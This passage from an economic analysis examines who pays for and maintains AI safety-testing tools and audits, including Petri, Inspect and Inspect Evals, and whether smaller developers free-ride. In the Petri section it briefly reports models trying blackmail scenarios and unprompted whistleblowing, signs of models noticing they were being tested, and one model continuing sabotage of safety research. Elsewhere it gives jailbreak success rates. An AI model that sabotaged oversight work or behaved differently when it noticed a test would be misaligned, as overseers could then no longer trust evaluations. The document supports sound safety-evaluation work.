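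That decision would largely determine the cost. A body that writes standards needs experts and meeting rooms, and the Forum does similar work on about $3 million a year. A body that tests every frontier model also needs computing power, specialists in biology and cybersecurity, and new tests to replace those that stop being useful.

Neither Stan nor 李 mentions a budget or a rule for dividing it. Copying FINRA would suggest unequal dues, because FINRA charges firms partly according to their revenue, staff and trading. But brokers that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, while members of a voluntary body can leave. If such a body charged Google far more than OpenAI, Google could threaten to leave. That threat would be more believable than the richest developer's refusal to pay in the standard model, because Google can test its own models without the body's help.

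Another option would be to charge developers for each model tested. Each developer would then pay for the costs it creates, but it could save money by having fewer models tested, which would work against the body's purpose.

Membership rules were also undecided in September. 李 reports that the working group did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, though the standards could later cover their models if those models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worried that the body would become a barrier to competitors. If three companies write and pay for the standards, others may get them free but have no say in them.

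Competition law may limit what the companies can pool. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the three had been working together for several weeks by mid-September without an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, argued that collective safety mattered more than getting an exemption. A proposal in the Senate would create a limited exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. This would reduce the legal risk for members of an information exchange, but it wouldn't obviously cover an agreement on who pays for testing.

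### Six companies and six audit bills

The standards body is still a plan, but the auditor commitments have a date. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed deadlines with the Trump administration's AI task force under an accord they had signed in September. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out what each company promised.

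| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Create an in-house group to check the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Put basic internal standards for those controls into effect |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping its promises |

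The accord does not pool any money. Each company is to hire its own auditor and presumably pay the bill. The auditors have no deadline. Like the tests that Thinking Machines commissioned, these audits do not contribute to a shared tool.

Separate audits avoid the free-rider problem, because a company that doesn't pay doesn't get one. They also avoid arguments over whether SpaceX should pay more than Anthropic. But they duplicate work. Suppose an auditor spends $3 million developing its tests and $1 million applying them to each company. If six companies each hired a different auditor, and each auditor developed its own tests, the total would be $24 million. With one shared set of tests, it would be $9 million, and the companies would still get six independent opinions.

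Each company would save $2.5 million if all six split the $3 million cost of that shared set equally. But if the tests were free to use once they existed, any company could wait for the other five to pay. An auditor may also prefer to keep its methods private, because they help it win clients. Even then, an auditor with several clients would spread some of the cost among them through its fees.

The planned standards body could supply part of what the auditors need, since one of its proposed tasks is to certify them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would then pay for rules that auditors at Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX could also follow. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about 35 times that of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so some companies that benefit without paying could be much richer than some that pay.

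## Open-source tools: who builds and maintains them

Several rich AI companies have built safety tools at their own expense and given them away, much as the wealth-only model would predict. Anthropic released Petri, Microsoft released PyRIT and Meta released Purple Llama. But the British government started Inspect, the framework that Petri now runs on, and a nonprofit has taken over Petri itself. Large developers are often willing to pay for the first version of a tool, but it is much less clear who pays to maintain it.

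### How Petri works

To test whether a model would blackmail somebody to prevent its own shutdown, a researcher without an auditing tool has to invent a company, write its emails, build imitation software for the model to use, run the test and read the results. Anthropic explains that a researcher using Petri writes a "seed instruction", a short description of what to investigate, and Petri's auditor model does most of the remaining work.

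The auditor writes the standing instructions for the model under test and plays the user. When the model tries to open a file or send an email, the auditor makes up the result. If the model resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. The judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on traits such as flattery or awareness of the test. *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' current documentation, mentions 38 of these scales. The judge must cite particular messages to justify each score, so a person can check its work.

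Petri came out of Anthropic's Fellows programme and MATS, a separate training programme for new safety researchers. Anthropic first released it in October 2025, with results for 14 models on 111 seed instructions. In these tests, models that found evidence of wrongdoing at an invented company sometimes tried to report it, even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy.

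The January 2026 update to Petri brought the number of seeds to 181. Anthropic also added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite anything too implausible. Together, the filter and more realistic seeds led to a median drop of 47% in signs that Claude models had noticed the test. To produce new results, Anthropic ran every seed twice on each model, once with its own auditor and once with OpenAI's. Judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then scored every transcript. That came to 362 conversations and 1,086 sets of scores per model, so updating Petri takes a good deal of computing as well as staff time.

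The UK AI Security Institute used a pre-release copy of Petri to build tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It later made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI safety research. The institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports an April 2026 round of these tests on four Claude models in 297 scenarios. None of the models started sabotage unprompted, but in 7% of cases where sabotage was already under way, one of them, Mythos Preview, continued it.

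Anthropic collaborated on that work and provided unreleased models for it. It therefore benefited from sharing methods it had helped to create, because an outside body used them to examine its models. Some expertise also carried over, since Kai Fronsdal, Petri's first author, worked on the sabotage study with Kirk, Souly and colleagues.

### After the handover

In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs. Anthropic said this would keep Petri independent of any AI developer, so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral. Meridian now develops Petri with the AI Security Institute's Red Team, a group that looks for weaknesses in models.

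Meridian has close ties to Inspect. According to *Case Study* (Allaire, 2024), J.J. Allaire led Inspect's development as a staff engineer at the Institute after working on well-known open-source projects such as RStudio. PyPI, the main index of free Python software, now lists an account in Allaire's name on the packages for Inspect, Scout, Petri, Bloom and Dish. Scout, the subject of Meridian Labs' *Transcript Analysis for AI Agents*, helps researchers study test records. Bloom, which Anthropic also started, tests one chosen behaviour in depth. Dish is a Petri add-on that examines a model inside real coding software, such as Claude Code. Much of the free software for safety testing seems to depend on a small group of people.

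Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Meridian's documentation names a funder. Anthropic's researchers have taken part in research on Dish, so the company probably still contributes some staff time. It is unclear whether it also gives Meridian money.

Upkeep costs money partly because large developers keep changing their products. Petri's auditor can write the first words of a model's reply, which helps test whether the model will continue a harmful reply. Many leading models no longer allow this, so Meridian has switched the feature off by default.

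Meridian Labs' *Dish* describes a similar problem. Coding software inserts details such as the date and the current folder into its conversations with a model. Dish has to find these details and let the auditor replace them, because they may contradict the auditor's story. Each product uses its own format, so if Anthropic or OpenAI changed theirs, somebody would have to update Dish. Engineers at the company that made the change could probably do that faster than anyone else, which gives large developers an advantage in this kind of work.

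Anthropic did not risk much by giving Petri to Meridian. If Meridian ran out of money, Anthropic could copy the last version and maintain it for its own use. A start-up with five engineers could also copy it but would struggle to keep the copy up to date. Small developers therefore have more reason to worry about Meridian's funding, though they can do much less about it.

### The price of upkeep

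The most detailed figures on upkeep come from Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made tests that run on Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute launched it in November 2024 with two research nonprofits, the Vector Institute in Canada and Arcadia Impact in Britain. It had more than 90 tests by September 2025, and the AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) puts the number at over 200 a year later.

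Arcadia Impact, which maintained the library under a contract with the Institute, published its budget in late 2025 when it asked donors for $50,000. It wanted the equivalent of three full-time staff for September to November, which would cost about £90,000. The Institute was offering £53,000, which after tax would pay for only 1.2 full-time staff, about two thirds of the engineering time needed just to answer contributors and fix faults promptly. Arcadia had also been paying some contractors out of its own budget.

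Without more money, Arcadia expected to either cut its management or stop nearly all bug fixing and review of outside code. Contributions in kind have a hidden cost because, even when a volunteer or a large developer donates a new test, someone still has to check that it works and maintain it for years.

When nobody maintains the tests, the work falls to their users. Users told Arcadia that some tests crashed and others finished but gave wrong results without warning. Many therefore checked the tests themselves, each repeating work that a maintainer could have done once for everyone. A developer can lose weeks to a neglected tool's faults even if the tool is free.

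Donors provided the $50,000. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, gave $10,000 from a fund for small grants, but thought a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands or even millions. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave $20,000 from a similar fund, but noted that evaluations are not his field.

At £90,000 for three months, the full team would cost £360,000 a year, or about $490,000 at the exchange rate in Arcadia's budget. Each member of the Frontier Model Forum appears to pay roughly that much in annual dues, so one more member's dues could have paid to maintain what was, by Arcadia's account, the largest central library of open-source AI tests.

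### Ten tools compared

The table covers ten well-known tools or pairs of tools. PyRIT and garak attack a model with known tricks to find its weaknesses. The Purple Llama collection includes cybersecurity tests, and AILuminate grades chatbots on their answers to hazardous requests. The last six rows describe arrangements in 2025.

| Tool | Started by | Maintained by | Paid for by | Known outside users |
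|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | AI Security Institute (government) | The Institute and Meridian Labs | British government; Meridian's funders not named | METR, Thomson Reuters, Allen Institute for AI |
| Inspect Evals | AI Security Institute, with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute (nonprofits) | Arcadia Impact, as of late 2025 | British government and donors | METR, RAND, the US government's CAISI |
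| Scout | Meridian Labs (nonprofit) | Meridian Labs | Not named | AI Security Institute |
| Petri and Bloom | Anthropic (large developer) | Meridian Labs | Anthropic until May 2026; since then not named | AI Security Institute, for Petri |
| lm-evaluation-harness | EleutherAI (nonprofit developer) | EleutherAI and volunteers | Donations and grants | Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Cohere |
| PyRIT | Microsoft (large developer) | Microsoft | Microsoft | Customers of Microsoft's cloud service |
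| garak | Leon Derczynski (academic) | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | Red Hat |
| Purple Llama | Meta (large developer) | Meta | Meta | Inspect Evals, which includes some of its tests |
| HarmBench | Center for AI Safety (nonprofit) and university researchers | Its authors | Mostly donations | Allen Institute for AI |
| AILuminate | MLCommons (industry consortium) | MLCommons | Members and sponsors | Developers whose models MLCommons grades |

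Large developers started three of the ten tools on the list. That count may overstate their importance, because a free tool from Microsoft gets attention that a student's wouldn't. But the list also leaves out large developers' contributions to other people's projects. Google DeepMind, for example, has published dangerous-capability tests that run on Inspect.

Open-source tools often pass from their founder to a different kind of maintainer. An academic started Garak, and a very rich company now maintains it. Petri moved from a rich company to a nonprofit. Who started a tool is therefore a poor guide to who pays for it now.

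### Counting who writes the code

Open-source projects keep a public record of every proposed change, which seems ideal for finding out who contributes. Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai*, a page of statistics about Inspect, counts 1,613 proposed changes from 155 accounts up to about September 2025. Three accounts made 1,000 of them, and two of those three are in Allaire's name.

The list shows account names but not employers. Seven of the top fifteen accounts have a British government label in their names and together made 317 proposals. Allaire's personal account made another 475, which brings the combined share to 49%. So people who worked for the AI Security Institute probably wrote at least half of the changes.

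Large developers have done some of the work on Inspect, since the UK AI Security Institute included frontier labs among its contributors in November 2024, but the institute did not say how much. By September 2025, no account outside the top fifteen had made more than 11 proposals, so a large developer's staff could have done much of the work from outside that group only if it was spread across many accounts.

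This concentration is normal for open-source software. Inspect's top fifteen accounts made 82% of the proposals. Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb (2002) studied the Apache web server, which had nearly 400 contributors, and found that the top fifteen made 83% of the changes but only 66% of those that fixed reported faults. Other contributors seem to help more with repairs than with new features.

Linux has much better records of contributors' employers. According to the Linux Foundation's 2017 report on the project, Intel's staff made 13% of recent changes, Red Hat's made 7% and Google's made 3%. Google had more than 30 times Red Hat's revenue and ran its business on Linux, but Red Hat's business was selling Linux and support for it. In this case, companies' contributions matched their stake in the software better than their wealth.

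Counts like these are a crude measure of effort, since one proposal might correct a spelling mistake while another takes a month to write. An automated account made 33 of Inspect's proposals. Code counts omit contributions made outside the project. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, built its own software, Hawk, for running Inspect in the cloud. The counts also leave out fault reports, such as the 11 that Fronsdal made for Inspect.

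AI has made the counts even less reliable. Tan and colleagues note that coding agents can greatly speed up work on small open-source projects. A developer with plenty of computing power can have an agent write dozens of plausible changes in an afternoon, with almost no staff time. The maintainers then have to work out which are good. Agents can help with that too, but someone has to take responsibility for a test that a government may use to judge whether a model is safe. The number of changes could therefore rise while work shifts from contributors to maintainers.

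The best coding agents also belong to large developers. A volunteer who uses one to work on a shared tool may be paying the developer a monthly fee and, as Tan and colleagues point out, giving it valuable training data. The developer can therefore gain from that work without contributing anything to the tool.

Paid staff time, when published, is a better measure of maintenance than the number of code changes. For example, Arcadia said it could afford 1.2 people instead of three, which is more informative than any count of its code.

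### Why give software away?

Economists began to study open-source software seriously around 2000, because skilled programmers were writing valuable programs and giving them away. In *Open Source Software*, Johnson (2002) showed that this could happen even if nobody was generous. In his model, everyone can use a program once one person has written it. Each programmer knows how much effort writing it would take them and how much they would benefit, but can only guess at both for other people.

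A programmer writes the program if the ratio of its cost to its value to them is lower than the probability that nobody else will write it. Suppose these ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With two programmers, each writes the program if their ratio is below 0.5, so there is a 25% chance that neither does. With ten programmers, each has more people to rely on, so the cutoff falls to about 0.18, and there is about a 14% chance that nobody writes it.

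The people who write the program are those who find it easy to write or especially useful, and wealth plays no direct part. Johnson's model also helps to explain why some useful software never gets written, since the people who could easily write a guide for beginners don't need one. Maintenance has a similar problem, because an engineer who finds a broken test can often fix a private copy in an hour, while a fix that works for everyone might take a day.

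In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2002) put more weight on reputation. Anyone can look at a programmer's public code, so good work may lead to a better job. Arcadia's main senior engineer joined as an unpaid contributor in July 2024 and had a paid contract by the following January. Reputation may also be why large developers can get safety tools built fairly cheaply, since many young researchers would like to have a tool such as Petri to their name.

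Companies can also profit by selling products that are used with the free software. Lerner and Tirole compare this to giving away razors to sell blades. Outsiders who run Petri have to pay for model access, and the main example in Meridian's documentation uses Claude models as both auditor and judge. Anthropic therefore earns something when outsiders follow that example, although the amount must be tiny compared with its other revenue.

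Von Hippel and von Krogh (2003), in *Open Source Software and the "Private-Collective" Innovation Model*, add that contributors get benefits that free riders miss. The people who build a test learn how it can fail, and they may enjoy the work. Once they have built it for themselves, publishing it costs very little, so even a small reward can make publication worthwhile. This argument fits Petri's release well, because Anthropic was already using automated auditors on its own models. The argument doesn't explain why anyone would keep supporting outside users, which costs money every year.

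Commercial tools attract support more easily because many companies' products depend on them. The Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation looks after open-source software for AI agents. *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Alibaba donated projects to the foundation, bringing its total to ten. Less than a year earlier, it had three. OpenAI donated a common format for connecting software to models, based on its own format. If other developers adopt it, customers can move to OpenAI more easily, though they can also leave more easily. A safety test seems less likely to bring in customers this way.

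### Which explanation fits which tool?

Microsoft's PyRIT, Meta's Purple Llama and NVIDIA's support for garak fit all three explanations equally well. Each company has wealth, AI products to protect and skilled engineers to do the work, so it is impossible to tell from these cases which of the three mattered. The strict version of the wealth-only model does not fit, however, because Amazon, the richest member of the Frontier Model Forum, started none of the ten tools.

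Anthropic seems to have created Petri more because of its own need for the tool than because of its wealth. It has much less money than Google or Microsoft, but it needed such a tool for its own models anyway.

EleutherAI's test harness is the clearest evidence against wealth as the explanation for who builds and maintains shared tools. EleutherAI is a small nonprofit that trains its own models and needed a consistent way to compare them with other people's. Tan and colleagues call the harness a de facto industry standard, so companies with thousands of times EleutherAI's resources have been using a tool it built and maintains. EleutherAI's stake in the tool and its skill explain this much better than wealth does, though donations paid for some of the work.

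Inspect also fits the idea that stakes and skill help explain who builds these tools. The AI Security Institute exists to test other organisations' models, so it needed a framework that worked with all of them, and it had an experienced open-source developer to lead the project. But the institute isn't an AI developer, and a model of how AI developers divide the cost of a tool doesn't account for a government that pays most of it.

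The UK AI Security Institute paid about 59% of the £90,000 for Inspect Evals, and Arcadia's proposal mentions no money from METR, RAND or CAISI, which also use the library. The wealth-only model predicts roughly this pattern of one large payer, several free riders and too little of the good. But the Institute has £66 million a year, and the full team would have cost about 0.5% of that, so a lack of money can't explain why it paid for fewer than half of the staff that Arcadia wanted. Its researchers called the library "core" to their work and "transformative". Perhaps the managers who set the budget did not see how much time the researchers were losing to faulty tests.

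None of these explanations covers Nanda's grant. Nanda directed money to a tool outside Nanda's field because it seemed useful to other people. The standard model leaves out this kind of motive, which helped keep Inspect Evals running for a few months at the end of 2025.

### Writing the test for one's rivals

A company that gives away a safety test also influences how people judge its competitors. In Petri's first published results, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic had built the tool, chosen the scenarios and run the comparison.

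The choice of scenarios can matter even if every score is fair. Suppose two models are tested on two kinds of scenario, where a lower score is better.

| Model | Flattery scenarios | Unrequested-action scenarios | Average with 70% flattery | Average with 30% flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

Model A looks safer in the first mix and model B in the second, although neither model has changed. Anthropic acknowledged the problem in January 2026, when it wrote that the mix of scenarios behind Petri's scores was "largely arbitrary". A company could benefit from this without cheating, because its researchers naturally write tests for the faults they already worry about, and those are probably the faults they have worked hardest to remove from their own models.

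There is some evidence against deliberate favouritism. Anthropic's first results placed one of its own older models, Claude Opus 3, among the two worst for flattery. Anthropic also warned that Sonnet 4.5's tendency to treat scenarios as possible tests made it harder to compare with other models. In January it used judges from three companies, which makes it less likely that a judge's bias towards its own company's models will decide the ranking. Because the code is public, rivals can find and report biased scenarios.

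The AI Security Institute has a similar interest in influence. Allaire wrote in 2024 that the open development of Inspect helped the Institute shape the standards and practices that others in the market follow. People may trust a government with this influence more than a competitor, but one organisation still has a large say in what counts as a proper safety test.

Meridian's control of Petri removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the scenarios Anthropic chose will keep shaping the results until somebody writes better ones. Anyone may propose new scenarios, so a company that thinks Petri is unfair to its models can write some itself. That gives OpenAI and Google a selfish reason to contribute to a tool that a rival started, and they have far more staff to do so than a start-up with the same complaint.

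## Do smaller developers free-ride?

The wealth-only model predicts that poorer developers will use shared safety tools and contribute nothing to them. The public record shows few clear cases of this. The Allen Institute for AI gives away a good deal. The Chinese company Moonshot AI comes closest to a free rider. For others, such as France's Mistral, it is unclear which tools they use.

A developer is a free rider if it benefits from a tool and could contribute to it but doesn't. Benefit is the easiest to show, because developers often name the tests they ran. Ability to contribute is harder, since a company may have plenty of investors' money but no engineers to spare. Showing that a developer doesn't contribute is hardest. An engineer may report faults from a personal account, and a company may pay a maintainer privately, so developers with no recorded contributions have often made some.

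The answer also depends on whether a developer must contribute to the same tool it uses. If a nonprofit tests with HarmBench and publishes a different benchmark, it hasn't contributed to HarmBench, but it would be odd to call it a free rider when the people who built HarmBench can use its benchmark in return. In the cases here, a contribution to any shared safety tool therefore counts. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run the model, does not. Open weights help safety researchers, but counting them would make every open-weight developer a contributor, however little it did about safety.

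### Five developers

| Developer | Shared safety tools it has used | Safety tools it has released | Free rider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (China) | Promptfoo, HarmBench, CyberSecEval | None known | Possibly |
| Allen Institute for AI (US nonprofit) | HarmBench, Inspect | Safety-Eval, WildGuard, WildJailbreak | No |
| Mistral (France) | None known | None known | Unclear |
| SK Telecom (South Korea) | None known | None known | Unclear |
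| Alibaba's Qwen team (China) | HarmBench, WildGuardTest | Qwen3Guard and a test set | No |

In 2025, Moonshot tested its Kimi K2 model with Promptfoo, the attack-testing tool that OpenAI has since agreed to buy. Promptfoo generated the hostile prompts and analysed the replies. The 47 kinds of test included HarmBench and Meta's CyberSecEval. Moonshot also based its separate framework for testing general abilities on EleutherAI's harness. Moonshot therefore relied on the work of at least four other organisations. The tests were also useful. K2 passed 98% of the plain tests for harmful content, but only 58% of the tests in which the attacker kept rewording a request for help with a crime.

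Moonshot can also afford to contribute. According to Sacra's investor-research profile *Moonshot AI*, the company raised $3.5 billion in July 2026 at a reported valuation of $35 billion. The full team that Arcadia Impact wanted for Inspect Evals would cost, per year, about 0.014% of the $3.5 billion.

Moonshot AI does give software away. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) lists fast low-level code for running models, a communication library and tools for running AI agents at scale. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot says it also wrote code for vLLM, a free program for running models, because K3's new design doesn't suit the usual way of storing text that a model has already read. So Moonshot has engineers who can work on shared software, at least when the work helps people run Kimi. None of these releases is a safety tool. Moonshot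 may still have sent Promptfoo corrections or paid for its commercial version, so the table has "possibly".

*Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's model card for K3, gives results on 45 benchmarks, none of them devoted to safety, though the company published a longer technical report separately. For the next model, K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with that material left in solved 90.5% of the tasks in an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 81% for the released version and 33.3% for K3. Running that comparison took real effort, but an in-house test doesn't help other developers unless Moonshot shares it.

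The Allen Institute is the clearest exception to the prediction. Besides Safety-Eval, it released WildGuard in 2024, a small model that detects harmful requests, harmful replies and refusals. Other developers can use it to score their own tests. The Institute also published about 92,000 labelled examples used to train and test WildGuard, and WildJailbreak, a further 262,000 examples based on harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. The Institute's purpose is open research, so a strong preference for sharing its work probably explains these releases more than wealth does.

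WildGuard was built on a free Mistral model, so Mistral has helped shared safety work indirectly. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, so it meets the condition of being able to contribute. Its moderation service, which flags harmful text, is a product for customers rather than a shared tool. Mistral's own use of shared safety tools is much harder to establish. Without evidence that it tests its models with other people's tools, it doesn't meet the first condition for free-riding.

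SK Telecom, a South Korean mobile operator, wrote its own safety test. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 224 hostile prompts in Korean, which staff wrote or collected at an in-house event. Most are conversations that build towards a harmful request over several messages (median six, maximum 78). SK Telecom used GPT-5 to judge the replies, so it presumably paid OpenAI for part of the test. When SK Telecom's own model reasoned before answering, 33.9% of attacks succeeded, compared with 21.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

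Those published figures give Korean customers some information about both models. If SK Telecom also released the prompts, it would clearly be a contributor, because English tests can easily miss what is offensive or dangerous in Korean. Its rival KT may already be a contributor. *KSAFE-MM* (2026) is a benchmark of Korean cultural risks for models that handle images as well as text. A research centre run by KT and Korea University supported half of the project, and grants, mostly from the Korean government, covered the rest. It is unclear how much of the centre's half was KT's own money.

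### Whose wealth counts?

Alibaba's Qwen team has both used and contributed to shared safety tools. In September 2025 it released Qwen3Guard, a family of models that label text as safe, unsafe or controversial, along with a test set. It checked the models on other groups' public data, including HarmBench and the Allen Institute's WildGuardTest.

If the Qwen team counts as a smaller developer, Qwen3Guard is a second exception to the prediction that poorer developers contribute nothing. But the team's parent, Alibaba, had revenue of about $137 billion in the year to March 2025, some 37 times OpenAI's in 2024. Counting Alibaba's wealth makes Qwen3Guard a contribution from a very rich company, which fits Olson's general idea that the large members provide the shared good. The strict wealth-only model still predicts that Alibaba would contribute nothing, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta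 all had higher revenue.

How much a developer can reasonably be expected to contribute also depends on its parent company's wealth. A set of safety models and a test set is a generous contribution from a team of a few dozen researchers, but a tiny one from a company with $137 billion in revenue. The same is true for SK Telecom, which takes in more than $10 billion a year, mostly from phone and internet customers.

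Investors differ from parent companies. Alibaba led a $1 billion investment in Moonshot in 2024, according to Sacra, but Moonshot can't spend the rest of Alibaba's money. It makes sense to count only the money an investor has handed over, and to count a parent's wealth only to the extent that the parent would let the model team use it, which outsiders rarely know.

### How much testing do smaller developers report?

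Case studies favour developers that publish long reports. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares developers more evenly, scoring 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what each had disclosed. Five questions concern risks: whether the company listed the risks it considered, published test results when it released the model, gave enough code and prompts for others to repeat the tests, named any outsiders who tested the model before release, and named any contractors who tested it for risks.

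| Group | Share of the five risk questions satisfied | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Giants | IBM 100%, Amazon 40%, Google 20%, Meta 20%, Alibaba 0% | 36% |
| Largest AI start-ups | Anthropic 60%, OpenAI 60%, xAI 0% | 40% |
| Smaller developers | AI21 Labs 60%, Writer 40%, DeepSeek 20%, Midjourney 0%, Mistral 0% | 24% |

This grouping by size is rough. The smaller developers report less on average, but the gap is entirely due to IBM, one of the giants. Without it, the giants' average falls to 20%. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk test results when they released their models, and only IBM made its tests repeatable. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, therefore reported more about risk than Google did.

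Cooperation with the index predicts the scores better than company size does. The seven companies that sent in their own reports average 49% on the risk questions, while the other six, for which Wan and colleagues searched public documents, average 13%. Some companies may have sent reports because they had more to say, but effort also matters. AI21 Labs gained 19 points out of 100 on the full index by supplying clarification after it saw its draft score.

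A company with a low score disclosed little, but it may have tested a lot. Google satisfied one of the five risk questions, although it has published dangerous-capability tests that other developers can run. Mistral's zero is therefore weak evidence that it ran no safety tests on its Medium 3 model. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may keep quiet because published risks could help customers sue. A small company with one lawyer may worry about lawsuits more than Google does.

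The index leaves out nonprofits, so it can't show how the Allen Institute compares. It also covers only prominent companies. One company that declined to take part said its team was too busy to write a report. The index doesn't name that company, and it may not have been a small one, since Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined.

### Using a tool without paying, and not testing at all

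A developer that runs no safety tests isn't free-riding on test software, because it doesn't use any. It is probably a bigger danger to everyone else than a developer that uses the software without paying.

Using Petri or HarmBench for free doesn't reduce what is available to others, though the tool's upkeep may suffer. A developer that doesn't test its models may release one with an unnoticed fault. If such a developer is free-riding on anything, it is the industry's shared reputation.

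The remedies also conflict, because a fee meant to stop free-riding can reduce testing. Suppose a start-up expects an audit to be worth $5,000 to it, and running the audit costs $1,000. If the software is free, the start-up runs the audit. If the tool's maintainers start charging $10,000, the start-up skips the audit and releases its model untested, and the maintainers get no money. A compulsory fee makes sense only for developers that would keep testing after paying it.

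Policymakers could therefore make things worse by treating both developers that don't test and those that test without paying as free riders. The first group needs a cheaper or easier way to test, or a legal duty to do so. The second needs a reason to contribute, and it is better that they keep using the tools in the meantime.

### What free software costs to run

Nobody seems to have published the full cost of a safety audit, though some researchers have done so for coding and web benchmarks. Moonshot's prices allow an estimate. Moonshot charges for K3 by the token, a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. A million tokens of input cost $3, or $0.30 if the model has recently processed the same text, and a million tokens of output cost $15.

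Suppose a developer runs Petri's 181 scenarios once each, with K3 as both auditor and judge, and each conversation lasts 30 turns. The auditor writes 4,000 tokens per turn, most of them reasoning, and the tested model writes 1,000. The auditor rereads everything written so far at each turn, which adds up to about 2.2 million tokens per conversation. Each conversation costs about $3.35 if the discount applies to all the repeated text and $8.80 if it never applies. The full set costs between $600 and $1,600, plus the cost of running the tested model.

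Thirty rounds of auditing during development would cost $18,000 to $48,000. The company Writer told Wan and colleagues that its flagship model cost $7 million to $8 million to build, so thirty audits would add less than 1%, which a company that can train such a model can afford. But even one audit is a noticeable expense for a team of three that spends a few thousand dollars adjusting a free model.

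Staff time is harder to find. Someone has to install the tool and adapt it. Someone also has to read the results, because automated judges make mistakes. Reading 181 transcripts at ten minutes each takes about 30 hours. Moonshot's settings for K2 imply roughly 700 to 1,400 attack prompts for each of the four models it compared. At one minute per reply, one round of human review across all four models would take 47 to 94 hours, and Moonshot did several rounds.

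Testing somebody else's open model on one's own machines costs much more. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more linked processors for running K3, so most small developers would have to pay Moonshot or another company for access. The British and American governments' testing institutes did some of the testing of K3, jointly assessing its hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

### Living off others' work, or shut out?

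The case for calling smaller developers free riders rests mainly on the well-funded ones. Moonshot has raised billions of dollars and built part of its safety testing from other people's tools. It contributes code to shared projects that help it sell Kimi, such as vLLM, so it could probably spare engineers for Promptfoo too. It probably favors vLLM because better support there brings it customers, whereas a better safety test brings few.

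Now that Promptfoo has been sold to OpenAI, Moonshot has a reasonable excuse not to contribute corrections to it, because they would be free labour for one of Moonshot's main competitors. That excuse doesn't apply to HarmBench or EleutherAI's harness.

The other reading is that smaller developers would take part if they could. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue that most people able to run expert evaluations at scale work for AI labs, and that companies building products on those labs' models "may be unable or unwilling" to test to the same standard. Their claim rests on argument rather than survey data, and it concerns companies that build applications, many of which never train a model. Some of the writers belong to Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that runs the public testing exercises the paper recommends. Still, their point about skills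 fits the cost estimates, in which computing is cheap for any serious developer but expert time is not.

The joint bodies are mostly closed to small developers as well. A typical start-up couldn't join the Frontier Model Forum, for example, even if it offered to pay full dues.

Some small developers contribute work that would not appear in a list of donors or code changes. After testing K2 with Promptfoo, Moonshot published several criticisms of the method. Some hostile prompts lost their meaning after repeated rewriting, so a model could pass without resisting anything, and some tests made sense only for models that operate other software. Promptfoo's maintainers could use these criticisms to improve the tool. Moonshot also published scores for DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, which saved others the work of comparing them.

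A developer can also contribute by letting outsiders attack its model. Kennedy and colleagues describe an exercise with the US standards agency in which 457 people enrolled to look for faults in three models. Four companies submitted models or applications for a second round, and the organisers chose the attackers from the 30 highest scorers. Another exercise, run with the Singapore government, covered nine countries and languages and produced data for new benchmarks. The exercises gave the companies skilled testing and the public evidence about how such systems fail.

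Developers may also contribute by being open about their training data, and poorer developers seem more willing to do so. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that released a model's weights, data and training code. With the data, anyone can check whether the model was trained on a benchmark's questions. None of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the tests of their models' abilities.

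These contributions are real, but most are by-products. Moonshot would have tested K2 anyway, and the companies in the public exercises wanted to find faults in their own systems. The contributions don't fund the dull work of fixing broken tests, which Inspect Evals needed more of.

Some smaller developers probably free-ride, while others can't afford to contribute. A three-person team probably can't, but Moonshot and Mistral probably can. The most likely free riders are mid-sized developers that could spare an engineer but aren't prominent enough for anyone to notice if they don't. This is an inference from a handful of cases, which don't include the thousands of small teams that publish no safety results.

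### The data that would decide

| Data | If smaller developers free-ride | If they are shut out |
|---|---|---|
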